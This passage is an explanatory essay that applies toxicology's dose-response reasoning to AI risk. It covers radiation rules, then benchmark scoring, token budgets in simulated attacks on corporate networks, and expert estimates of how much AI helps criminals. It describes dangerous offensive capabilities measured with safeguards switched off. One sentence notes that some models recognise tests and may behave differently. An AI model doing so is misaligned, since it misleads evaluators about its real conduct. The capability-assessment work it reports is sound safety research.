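For a carcinogen with no known safe level, the EPA's straight line to zero usually starts at the BMDL. Suppose the BMDL for a 10% increase in tumours, which toxicologists write as BMDL10, is 2 mg/kg/day. The slope is then

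0.1 ÷ 2 = 0.05 per mg/kg/day

and the dose with an estimated lifetime risk of one in a million is

0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 mg/kg/day

This dose is 100,000 times lower than the BMDL. Because the line starts from a lower confidence limit, the EPA treats the resulting risk as a plausible upper bound and acknowledges that the true risk could be lower, even zero.

European assessors usually avoid calculating a probability. For substances that cause cancer by damaging DNA, EFSA recommended in 2005 that they calculate a margin of exposure, which is the BMDL10 divided by the amount people take in. EFSA considers a margin of 10,000 or more to be of low concern for public health. This figure is the usual safety factor of 100 multiplied by another 100 for two further uncertainties. People differ in how well their cells repair DNA and control division, and nobody knows the shape of the curve below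 the BMDL10, which is itself a dose with an effect.

For the chemical in the example, the three approaches give very different doses:

| Approach | Calculation | Dose (mg/kg/day) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, with a safety factor of 100 | 2 ÷ 100 | 0.02 |
| Margin of exposure of 10,000 | 2 ÷ 10,000 | 0.0002 |
| Linear, with a risk of one in a million | 0.000001 ÷ 0.05 | 0.00002 |

An assessor who decides that the chemical has a threshold therefore allows a thousand times as much of it as one who uses the linear model and a one-in-a-million target. This decision affects the allowed amount far more than the choice between a NOAEL and a BMDL does.

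The European and American numbers are closely related. If the straight line is right, the risk is 0.1 divided by the margin of exposure, so a margin of 10,000 corresponds to one cancer per 100,000 people. For acrylamide, which forms when people fry or roast starchy food, EFSA calculated in 2015 that the margin was 425 for average adults and 50 for the toddlers who ate the most acrylamide. It concluded that this was a concern, although studies of people had not clearly linked acrylamide in food to cancer. On a straight line, a margin of 425 would mean about 24 cancers per 100,000 people.

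EFSA doesn't publish that second kind of number because readers may take it for a forecast of actual cases. The worry is reasonable, but a government can't use a margin of exposure to work out how many cancers it would prevent by spending money on the problem. The margin is most useful for deciding which substances to deal with first.

### The case for a threshold

Most toxicologists accept that many kinds of harm have thresholds. A small enough amount of acid, for example, burns no one. The body also breaks down poisons, repairs damaged DNA and kills cells it cannot repair. These defences may cope with small doses and fail only at large ones.

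At very high doses, saccharin makes crystals form in the urine of rats. The crystals injure the lining of the bladder, and the cells that grow back sometimes become cancerous. Human urine has a different composition, and people consume far too little saccharin to cause this effect. In 2000 the US government removed saccharin from its list of likely carcinogens. The straight-line estimates from the 1970s were wrong because they extrapolated to people at low doses from a process that occurs only in rats at high doses.

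Chloroform forms when water companies disinfect drinking water with chlorine. The EPA set a health goal of zero for it, even though the agency's own scientists had concluded that chloroform causes tumours only at doses high enough to kill cells. In 2000 a federal appeals court struck down the goal because the agency had not used the best available science. In a later assessment, the EPA treated a dose of 0.01 mg/kg/day as low enough to protect people from cancer and other effects.

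In both cases, researchers had worked out how the chemical causes tumours. Without that knowledge, an apparent threshold, like a NOAEL, may only mean that the experiment was too small to detect an effect.

For radiation, scientists disagree about the mechanism. In 2005 the French Academy of Sciences and the National Academy of Medicine argued that cells defend themselves more effectively at low doses, so the linear model probably overestimates the risk at those doses. The same year, a US National Academies committee reviewed much of the same literature and endorsed the linear model. A staff paper that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission quotes in its proposal explains that a threshold seems unlikely because it would require either that DNA repair work perfectly at low doses or that a single track of radiation through a cell be harmless. Other defences, such as the death of damaged cells, are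 efficient but can fail.

Even if a threshold exists, it might not justify weaker limits. The proposal also cites a 2020 analysis that concluded any threshold for cancer would be no higher than 1 rem, while American radiation workers may legally receive 5 rem every year.

### Why a whole population might have no threshold

Kenny Crump, who later proposed the benchmark dose, and three colleagues published the strongest theoretical argument for linearity in 1976. People get cancer even without the chemical. If the chemical speeds up a process that is already producing tumours, its dose adds to a background, and people start partway up the curve rather than at the bottom. Most smooth curves look straight over a short enough stretch, so the effect of a small additional dose is roughly proportional to its size. This argument holds even if a tiny dose can't harm a previously healthy cell.

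The squared curve shows how much difference this can make. Suppose the background has the same effect as a dose of 0.2:

*P* = 1 − exp(−0.075(*d* + 0.2)²)

With no added dose, 0.3% of people get the disease. An added dose of 1 still produces an extra risk of 10%, as before. But the extra risk from an added dose of 0.001 is now about 1 in 33,000, nearly 300 times higher than on the squared curve without a background. When *d* is small, the squared term is negligible, so the extra risk is almost exactly proportional to *d*.

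*Science and Decisions*, a National Research Council report of 2009, applied similar reasoning to people who each have a threshold. Their thresholds differ because of age, genes, illness and other exposures. At any dose, the share of people affected is the share whose thresholds lie below it. Some people are already so close to their thresholds that a small additional dose makes them ill. The population curve can therefore rise from zero dose even though every individual has a threshold. For this reason, the committee recommended that assessors estimate probabilities at low doses for diseases other than cancer as well.

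Variation among people is not enough by itself to produce the linear result. Suppose thresholds follow the lognormal distribution that Chiu and Slob used, and 10% of people have a threshold below 1. If σ is 1, which is a little more variation than for their typical chemical, the share of people with a threshold below 0.001 is far less than one in a trillion. If σ is 2, it is about one in a million. The linear curve gives one in 10,000. So for ordinary amounts of variation, the linear result depends on the background having already brought some people to the point where a small added dose affects them.

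Lorenz Rhomberg and colleagues challenged that assumption in 2011, in a paper whose title calls linear extrapolation for diseases other than cancer "the exception, not the rule". They argued that a chemical adds to the background only if it acts through the same biological process as the existing disease. The body also compensates for small disturbances, so a slightly larger disturbance need not make anyone ill. These are good objections to using a straight line for every chemical, but they are less convincing for pollutants that worsen common diseases, such as the fine particles in smoke, because many people already have heart or lung disease and already breathe other particles.

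Lead shows that a straight line is not always the most cautious option. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues combined data on 1,333 children. As the concentration of lead in blood rose from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, children lost an estimated 3.9 IQ points. Over the next 10 micrograms, they lost only another 1.9. A straight line based on children with high exposures would therefore have underestimated the harm at low exposures.

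### What nuclear workers show

The best evidence on low doses of radiation probably comes from INWORKS, a study of nuclear workers in France, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most earlier evidence came from survivors of the atomic bombs, who received their doses almost instantly. Nuclear workers receive small doses over many years, which is much closer to the situation regulators worry about. They also wear badges that measure their exposure.

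David Richardson and colleagues published the latest results on solid cancers in the *BMJ* in 2023. Of the 309,932 workers they followed, 103,553 had died, 28,089 of them from solid cancers. The death rate from these cancers rose by 52% per gray (90% confidence interval 27% to 77%). For the radiation in this study, a gray is about 100 rem. When the researchers looked only at doses below 10 rem, the estimate was 112% per gray (90% confidence interval 45% to 180%).

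These results count against the idea that doses of several rem spread over a career are harmless. They also don't support the common assumption that radiation does less damage per rem when people receive it slowly, since the slope at low doses was, if anything, steeper.

The average worker in the study received around 2 rem. By the study's main estimate, that would raise cancer deaths by only about 1%, and a small difference in some other cause of cancer could produce an effect of that size. The researchers had no direct data on smoking, although leaving out deaths from lung cancer made little difference. Over a 40-year career, natural radiation would also give a typical person about 10 rem, several times the average dose from the job. For workers who received less than about 2 rem, the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. The study therefore supports a roughly linear effect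 down to a few rem, but it can't confirm that the effect stays linear at the thousandths of a rem that someone living near a power plant might receive.

### Could a low dose be good for you?

Edward Calabrese, a toxicologist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, argues that small doses of many harmful agents are beneficial, an effect called hormesis. Under hormesis, the dose-response curve dips below the background rate of harm before it rises. The proposed explanation is that mild stress activates the body's defences, which repair more damage than the stress caused.

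In 2001 Calabrese and Linda Baldwin reported a search of more than 20,000 toxicology articles for experiments with enough low doses to test the idea. Of the 668 usable dose-response curves they found, 245 (37%) met their criteria for hormesis. There is also laboratory evidence for a mechanism. Human cells given a small dose of radiation sometimes suffer less damage from a larger dose soon afterwards. *Radiation and Risk*, an article in the magazine *Los Alamos Science*, accepts that such adaptive responses occur in human cells but says it is unsettled whether they occur in people. It also warns that when places with more radiation have less disease, some other difference between the places may be the cause.

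Calabrese has collected enough examples to show that hormesis happens. His figure of 37% doesn't show how often a low dose makes an animal healthier overall, because many of the experiments measured something like growth. In 2005 Kristina Thayer and colleagues objected that an apparent benefit in one organ can come with harm in another, and that a dose that helps one person may hurt a more sensitive one. Light drinking, for example, increases the risk of breast cancer even if it protects the heart, which is disputed. Natural radiation and other everyday stresses may also already provide any useful stimulus.

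In February 2015 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian nuclear power and radioactive materials in the United States, received three petitions asking it to abandon the linear model, largely because of hormesis. The petitioners wanted to double the limit for workers to 10 rem a year, raise the limit for the public to the same level, and end the stricter limits for pregnant women and children. The NRC refused in 2021. It found no compelling evidence that hormesis should guide radiation protection, and noted that no authoritative scientific advisory body supported using it that way. The refusal seems right, particularly because the proposal would have let the public, including children, receive 100 times the existing public limit.

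### The US radiation rule

US rules set maximum doses of radiation and also require companies to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) below those limits. ALARA follows naturally from the linear no-threshold model (LNT), in which every bit of radiation carries some risk. If that model is right, reducing a legal dose still saves lives, and the remaining question is whether the reduction is worth the cost.

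On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the NRC to reconsider both LNT and ALARA and to consider fixed limits instead. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the order said the two "lack sound scientific basis" and lead to irrational results, such as protecting people from less radiation than they receive from nature. Later that year the Department of Energy dropped ALARA for the reactors it oversees, without public rulemaking.

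In July 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published its own proposal, in which it rejected the order's scientific criticism but accepted much of its practical criticism. The NRC calls the linear model "the most appropriate available consensus model" and concludes that the evidence doesn't support basing the rules on a threshold for cancer. But it would delete "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) from its regulations. It argues that companies and inspectors have come to treat the phrase as meaning "as low as possible", at great expense and for little benefit.

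In place of ALARA, companies would follow a "graded approach", with more precautions at higher doses. The main levels Zhang gives for workers are 0.1 rem a year, above which they need training, and 0.5 rem, above which they need individual monitoring. Both are existing requirements. The worker limit would remain 5 rem a year, and the NRC could in some cases approve higher limits for the public. Below the worker limit, companies could decline to add protection by showing that it costs too much. An example of a reasonable maximum is $5,200 per person-rem, which is one rem received by one person.

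The NRC derived that price from the linear model by multiplying about $9 million, the value it places on preventing one death, by a risk of just under 6 deaths per 10,000 person-rem. If there were a threshold, preventing a dose below it would be worth nothing. The proposal thus keeps LNT for deciding what a dose reduction is worth, but removes the general duty to look for reductions.

Supporters say the change would make the rules clearer. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying "We're just removing the ambiguity". Industry representatives told her that companies would still have reasons to keep doses low, and the NRC points out that work in areas with more radiation is slower and more expensive. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection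 and Measurements, said that a worker who puts on a respirator and full protective clothing to avoid a small dose may work more slowly and suffer heat stress, which could be worse for them than the radiation.

Critics accept that some companies apply ALARA badly but see no need to abolish it. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told McDermott that the principle already allows companies to weigh costs, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) should improve it. Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, had expected the agency to clarify the word "reasonable". The NRC says a clarification wouldn't last. In its own draft analysis, the agency estimates that the whole rule would save industry only about $9.5 million a year, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that ALARA has been holding back nuclear power. However, the estimate leaves out benefits that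 the agency couldn't quantify.

The critics' more serious point is that the old limits depended on ALARA. Workers' average doses have stayed far below 5 rem under ALARA. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends an average of no more than 2 rem a year, and the NRC previously declined to adopt that limit partly because workers were already receiving less. Higley told McDermott that the US may need to match the international limit if it drops ALARA.

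The proposal would also loosen one standard for the public directly. The limit on the annual dose from a nuclear plant's emissions to a hypothetical person at the property line would rise from 0.01 rem to 0.025. A chest X-ray gives about 0.01 rem. On the linear model, 70 years at the old limit would cause fatal cancer in about 1 person in 2,500, and 70 years at the new limit in about 1 in 1,000. The NRC says real doses would be far lower, because people live farther away and the emissions disperse. Even so, a risk of 1 in 1,000 is much higher than the 1 in a million that regulators often aim for with chemicals.

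The executive order set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for the final rules, and in March officials said they were on course to meet it, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). The radiation rule then fell behind. Public comments closed on 31 August, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which tracks the agency's own schedule, listed 17 February 2027 as the planned date for the final version. *Up & Atom*, the law firm Morgan Lewis' blog on nuclear regulation, describes rules the NRC finished in October, on reactor designs that other departments had authorized, and in November, on contested licensing hearings, but none on radiation protection. As of early December 2026, the NRC therefore appears not to have finalized the change, and ALARA remains in its regulations.

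## What could serve as the dose in AI testing

Both sides in the dispute over radiation agree on how to measure the dose, but AI researchers still have to choose what to plot as the dose on the horizontal axis. The main candidates are a model's percentage score on a benchmark, the hardest task it has solved, a statistical estimate of its underlying ability, the length of the tasks it can complete, and the amount of computing it is allowed to use on each attempt.

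The computing budget is the only candidate that an experimenter can vary without changing the model. The others describe the model itself, so they are closer to a chemical's potency than to a dose. They are useful to a developer who is about to release a new model and wants to know how much more harm it could do than the previous one. An analyst who wants to know what a criminal could achieve with $1,000 needs a curve for a single model, with spending on the horizontal axis.

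### Percentages and hardest tasks

Toxicologists routinely divide doses by 10 or 100. They can do this because milligrams form a ratio scale, which has equal units and a true zero. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, which has equal units but an arbitrary zero, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale, which gives only the order.

A percentage score is only an ordinal measure of ability. Suppose one model answers 20 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 40. If the test's designers add 100 easy questions that both models answer correctly, the scores become 60% and 70%. The second model's score was double the first's and is now only a sixth higher, though neither model has changed. Dividing a score by ten therefore doesn't give any definite lower level of ability.

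Percentages also stop distinguishing models as they approach 100%. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models on hacking tasks, many of them "capture the flag" exercises in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that such exercises may be approaching saturation, the point at which the best models solve nearly everything.

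The hardest task a model has solved is a more natural measure of danger, and evaluators can express it as the time a skilled person needs for the same task. Researchers have used this measure, with a set of hacking tasks called Cybench, to ask experts how much a model would help an attacker. Evaluators can divide the time by ten, as toxicologists divide a NOAEL to add a safety margin. But like a NOAEL, the measure can only take values included in the test, and it ignores most of the results. It also depends on how many times evaluators let the model try each task. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts.

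### Estimating ability from the pattern of answers

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, uses all the answers and allows for some questions being harder than others. In its common two-parameter form, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* (theta) is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is the question's discrimination, which determines how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. If *a* is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and one three units above it succeeds 95% of the time. A computer estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the full table of right and wrong answers.

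Toxicologists often fit this curve to animal data, with the logarithm of the dose in place of *θ* and the logarithm of the dose that affects half the animals in place of *b*. Ability could therefore go on the horizontal axis, but it forms at best an interval scale, because its zero is set by convention, usually at the average of the models tested. Lowering *θ* by 2.3 divides the odds of success by 10 on a question with a discrimination of 1, and by 100 on a question with a discrimination of 2. An assessor therefore has no single number by which to divide a model's ability to get a tenth of the effect.

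The theory also explains saturation. The information that a question provides about a model's ability is

*I* = *a*²*P*(1 − *P*)

This is greatest when the model has an even chance of success. At a 98% chance, the question provides about a thirteenth as much.

The largest application of the method to AI safety tests so far is *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, a team that includes two AISI researchers. They gave 192 models eight benchmarks with 5,255 questions in all. The benchmarks measured how safely the models behave, such as whether they refuse harmful requests, rather than dangerous capabilities. One success was that, for several benchmarks, about ten questions chosen to suit each model were enough to estimate the full score, which cut the cost of testing by 97–99%.

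But the researchers could not reduce safety to one number. A single underlying trait explained only 47% of the variation between models. Three traits explained 77%: strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and the handling of requests whose harm depends on context. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so an average of the eight scores would have hidden this trade-off. Hacking ability may also consist of several traits. A model could be good at finding flaws in software but bad at moving through a network unnoticed, and an attack may need both.

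Using *θ* as a dose would also raise two technical problems. First, the formula assumes that, for a model of given ability, success on one question doesn't affect success on the next. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that some AI benchmarks violate this assumption, and a simulated attack clearly does if each step depends on the one before. Second, *Position* (2025) points out that two models with the same percentage score can have different values of *θ* if they fail on questions with different discrimination. A developer that used *θ* in a capability threshold would have to say so, because the percentage score might put the same model on the other side of the threshold.

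### Time horizons

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes at a chosen success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. This resembles a benchmark dose, with 80% success as the chosen response. Minutes form a ratio scale, so it is meaningful to say that a time horizon has doubled, which isn't true of a percentage score. AISI estimated that the best models' horizon had doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026.

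Human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty, though. AI models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks had human times of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the data could not show where its success would start to fall. Time horizons therefore also saturate when a model can reliably solve the longest tasks in the test.

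A ratio scale doesn't determine the shape of the harm curve either. A model with a ten-hour time horizon isn't necessarily ten times as dangerous as one with a one-hour horizon.

### Computing as a dose

Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and evaluators can limit how many tokens a model may use. This limit comes closest to a dose in the ordinary sense, because evaluators can give the same model 10 million tokens or 100 million and record what happens.

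The closest thing to a measured dose-response curve comes from The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that AISI built. Folkerts and colleagues used it to evaluate AI agents in a 2026 paper. The network has about 20 machines in four sections. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and works alone.

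AISI recorded the average number of steps each model completed as it used more tokens, up to 100 million. Results differ greatly between generations. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the curve for GPT-4o, from 2024, flattens early. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts. A later version finished in 6 of 10. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 then came close to completing the whole simulation.

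Within each generation, more tokens generally meant more progress, and Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million. The chart has a logarithmic horizontal axis, as many toxicology charts do, so equal distances represent equal multiples of the dose. A straight line would mean that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens adds as many steps as going from 1 million to 10 million, but takes ten times as many additional tokens.

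Toxicologists give each dose to a separate group of animals, whereas AISI's curves track the same runs as they use more tokens, so a run that gets stuck early affects every later point. For some models, AISI had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 beyond that, so a bend in the curve at that point could come from the smaller sample.

The steps are also unequal. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps but never completed all of them, so an average of half the steps does not mean a 50% chance of a successful attack.

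Like milligrams of different chemicals, tokens from different models are not equivalent doses. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another downloadable model. Dollars may be a better unit for comparing models because real attackers have budgets, but prices change quickly.

Computing also works as a dose only for some tasks. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, AISI found that additional tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. On a set of medical tasks, every model stopped improving within the standard budget. For software and hacking tasks, AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs follows a power law in the time a human needs for the task, so doubling the human time multiplies the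 tokens by a fixed factor. If that relation holds for new models, evaluators could convert between tokens and human time.

### A harder network

The Last Ones had weak defences, and its designers had planted a route into it. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on a network with stronger security and no planted route. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so these results measure the models' capability rather than what the public can get them to do.

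If the 12 runs were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is at least 78%, with 95% confidence. But every model tested scored either 0% or 100%, so the results give almost no information about the shape of the curve across models.

The costs are more informative. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. Toxicologists compare the potency of drugs using the ED50, the dose that affects half the subjects. Because every completed run succeeded, the median costs are roughly ED50s in dollars. By that measure, GPT-6.2 Astra is about two and a half times as potent as GPT-6 Astra.

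Even $429 is a small sum for a criminal gang or a government. Toxicologists have to extrapolate down from high doses, but AI evaluators often have to extrapolate up, because their test budgets are modest and a determined attacker could spend far more. AISI has found that fixed-budget tests can systematically underestimate what the newest models can do.

### From a dish of cells to a dose in the body

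A set of questions is much cheaper than a simulated network. In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), Steph Batalis, a biochemist who writes on AI and biology, compares AI evaluations with laboratory experiments. She points out that a drug may kill cancer cells in a dish and then fail in an animal because it never reaches the tumour. Her comparison can be extended to different kinds of AI test. Question sets, like cell assays, are quick, cheap and repeatable, but they test one isolated ability. Simulated networks are more like animal studies because many parts have to work together, although the whole is still a stand-in for the real target. Trials in which people use a model to attempt a task would correspond to studies of human volunteers.

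Toxicologists have a method for turning the concentration that affects cells into a dose for a whole person. They measure how quickly liver cells break the chemical down and how much of it binds to proteins in the blood. From these figures and human physiology, they calculate the blood concentration that a given daily dose would produce. Then they work backwards:

Equivalent dose = concentration that affects cells ÷ blood concentration per unit of dose

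In an invented example, a chemical affects cells at 3 micromoles per litre, and a daily dose of 1 mg/kg produces 1.5 micromoles per litre in the blood. The equivalent dose is therefore 2 mg/kg/day, assuming that blood concentration rises in proportion to dose. In people who clear the chemical slowly, a daily dose of 1 mg/kg might produce 6 micromoles per litre, so the equivalent dose would be only 0.5 mg/kg/day.

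Toxicologists can also make the comparison in the other direction. *Are Non-animal Systemic Safety Assessments Protective?* (Middleton, Reynolds and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by Unilever researchers, estimated the peak blood concentrations from 24 uses of 10 chemicals, including ordinary caffeine consumption and a caffeine overdose. The researchers then divided the lowest concentration that affected cells by the peak blood concentration. A large ratio suggests low risk. At best, the method cleared 9 of 13 low-risk uses and none of the 5 high-risk ones. The researchers chose their cut-off partly from the same data, so it still needs testing on other chemicals.

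A comparable conversion for AI would use a model's score on a question set to predict how often it succeeds in a realistic attack. To build one, researchers would need results on both kinds of test for many models. AISI's results show how far off a prediction might be. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks, but on the simulated networks it only matched Opus 4.5, which was three months older.

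The conversion would also have to allow for how much of the model's ability reaches the attacker, as toxicologists allow for absorption. This depends on the model's safeguards and the attacker's skill. A deeper difficulty is that AI researchers have no known mechanism linking test answers to attacks. Toxicologists can rely on known physiology, such as blood flow through the liver, which stays the same when they test a new chemical. Without a comparable mechanism, the AI conversion would be purely statistical and could fail with the next generation of models.

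Middleton and colleagues avoided part of this problem by not trying to predict any particular illness. They chose assays sensitive enough to pick up early disturbances in cells, so that a chemical could count as low-risk if people's exposure was far below the level that caused any effect. Question sets could screen AI models in the same way, since a model that fails basic questions about computer networks is unlikely to break into one alone. This is a sensible use, but it will mostly identify small models as low-risk, because frontier models passed the basic questions long ago.

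### Whether the test measures the right ability

A measure can have equal units and leave room for higher scores but still be useless as a dose if it tracks the wrong thing. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Batalis asks her readers to name the capital of Laos, then lets them choose from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Many people who can't name the capital unaided will pick it from the list. Similarly, she writes, a model that can find errors planted in a laboratory protocol may not be able to help someone whose experiment has failed.

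Anyone who had used a near-top score on one hacking test as the dose would have badly overestimated the response in the next. GPT-5.6 Sol almost completed The Last Ones but never solved Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved in a different test, which uses real software and hardware without planted flaws. The Last Ones also has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* calls it the best available public proxy for the ability to carry out a long attack alone, but not a direct estimate of how often real attacks would succeed.

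The problem extends beyond these particular tests. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 popular AI benchmarks and found that every one had a significant risk of misleading its users in at least one respect. For example, developers may train a model on the test questions, which raises its score more than its ability. Some models also recognize when they are being tested and may behave differently.

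The most direct remedy is to compare test results with what happens after release, as *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) recommends. Drug regulators already do this. After COVID-19 vaccination began, reports from doctors and patients helped reveal inflammation of the heart muscle, and officials changed the dosage advice for boys and young men aged 12 to 17, the group most affected. For AI misuse, the equivalent would be a record of which model each real attacker used, how much computing it consumed and whether the attack succeeded. Researchers could then check whether any of the proposed doses predicts the outcome.

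## Estimating how attack success rises with AI capability

There is no record yet of how often real attacks succeed at each level of AI capability, so researchers ask specialists to estimate it. They describe an AI model of a certain ability, ask how often attackers with access to it would succeed, and repeat the question for more capable models. A line through the answers looks much like a dose-response curve, but it plots what specialists believe about attacks rather than observed results, such as how many animals fell ill in a toxicology study.

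### The Cybench pilot

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes a pilot study by the nonprofit SaferAI that appears to be the first attempt to draw such a curve from an AI benchmark. In the study's scenario, criminals send targeted phishing emails to an S&P 500 company, install malware, spread through the network, and steal data or money or demand a ransom. The pilot covered only one step, developing and deploying the malware. The experts had to assume that the phishing had already worked and that the criminals had full use of the AI model, with no safeguards.

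The tasks in Cybench come from hacking competitions, so each has a solving time, set by the fastest human team. The researchers picked five tasks with times from 7 to 330 minutes. The easiest involves finding hidden text in a malicious script, and the hardest involves getting past a firewall and running code on the server behind it. For each task, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if that was the hardest task the model could solve. The organizers told them the chance without AI was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters in another study.

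The organizers invited 20 specialists, of whom 11 accepted and seven completed the workshop. The researchers excluded two of the seven, who had misunderstood the question, which left five complete sets of estimates.

The workshop followed the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". For each task, the experts read a description, wrote down a first estimate, discussed everyone's estimates in one of two groups, and then gave a final estimate. This took 15 minutes per task. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree. One expert, for example, lowered their estimate for the easiest task from 75% to 30%.

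The table shows the final estimates. For the first two tasks, it includes two experts who gave no later ones.

| Hardest task solved | Human time | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 min | 28–29% | 25.5–30% | 28% |
| Network Tools | 42 min | 35–45% | 27–28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 123 min | 32–45% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 min | 55–60% | 33% | 48% |
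| Frog WAF | 330 min | 70–75% | 38% | 58% |

The researchers used Bayesian interpolation to turn these points into a curve. This method gives each possible curve a probability based on how well it fits the estimates. Where the experts disagree, their estimates constrain the curve less, so the uncertainty band is wider. There are too many possible curves to check them all, so the researchers used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a procedure that moves between curves at random but spends more time on the more likely ones. They caution that the result shows a general trend, not a precise probability for each solving time.

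Experts estimated a 30–35% chance of success with the models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 40–65% with a model that could solve all of Cybench. Models can now solve nearly all of Cybench, so the higher estimate applies to models that exist. If the experts were right, criminals with unrestricted access to such a model should succeed at this step 1.6 to 2.6 times as often as they would without AI.

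The range is wide mainly because the two groups disagreed. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that competition tasks are isolated puzzles, whereas real malware has to work in a messy environment. It also thought that few criminals know how to use a model well. The 58% average for the hardest task therefore falls between two opinions, and no expert's estimate was close to it.

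We can gauge the size of the disagreement with toxicologists' benchmark dose. With a background success rate of 25%, an extra risk of 10% means a success rate of 32.5%. If we draw straight lines between each group's average estimates, Group A's line reaches that rate at a human solving time of about 18 minutes and Group B's at about 3 hours 45 minutes, which is about 12 times as long.

The experts' estimates also weren't independent. In Group A, one expert raised their estimate for the fourth task from 40% to 55% after a discussion with two colleagues who had said 55% and 60%. In Group B, an expert wrote that the discussion had shifted their attention from how hard the task was to how realistic it was. If the organizers had divided the experts differently, the average might have been quite different.

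Some of the rise may come from the design of the workshop. The experts saw the tasks in order of difficulty, and some said afterwards that they had felt inclined to raise their estimate with each task. They also asked how strong the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the task every time or only once. The scenario didn't include these details, so different experts made different assumptions.

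### From one step to a whole attack

In December 2025 SaferAI extended the approach to complete attacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success at each step of the attack, and the damage from a successful attack.
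3. Estimate these quantities for a world without AI, using incident reports, statistics and case studies.
4. Choose an indicator of AI capability for each quantity, usually an AI benchmark.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if a model could solve increasingly difficult tasks.
6. Combine everything into an estimate of annual harm, with its uncertainty.

The fifth step is a more careful version of the pilot. The "hardest task" is now one that the model solves more than nine times out of ten, while it usually fails at anything harder. Experts have weeks to answer instead of minutes. To reduce overconfidence, they give four numbers for each question: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two.

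The rule for combining probabilities depends on how the parts of an attack relate. If the attacker has to succeed at every part, the modeller multiplies the probabilities. If one success is enough and the attacker can try everything, the formula for two independent options is

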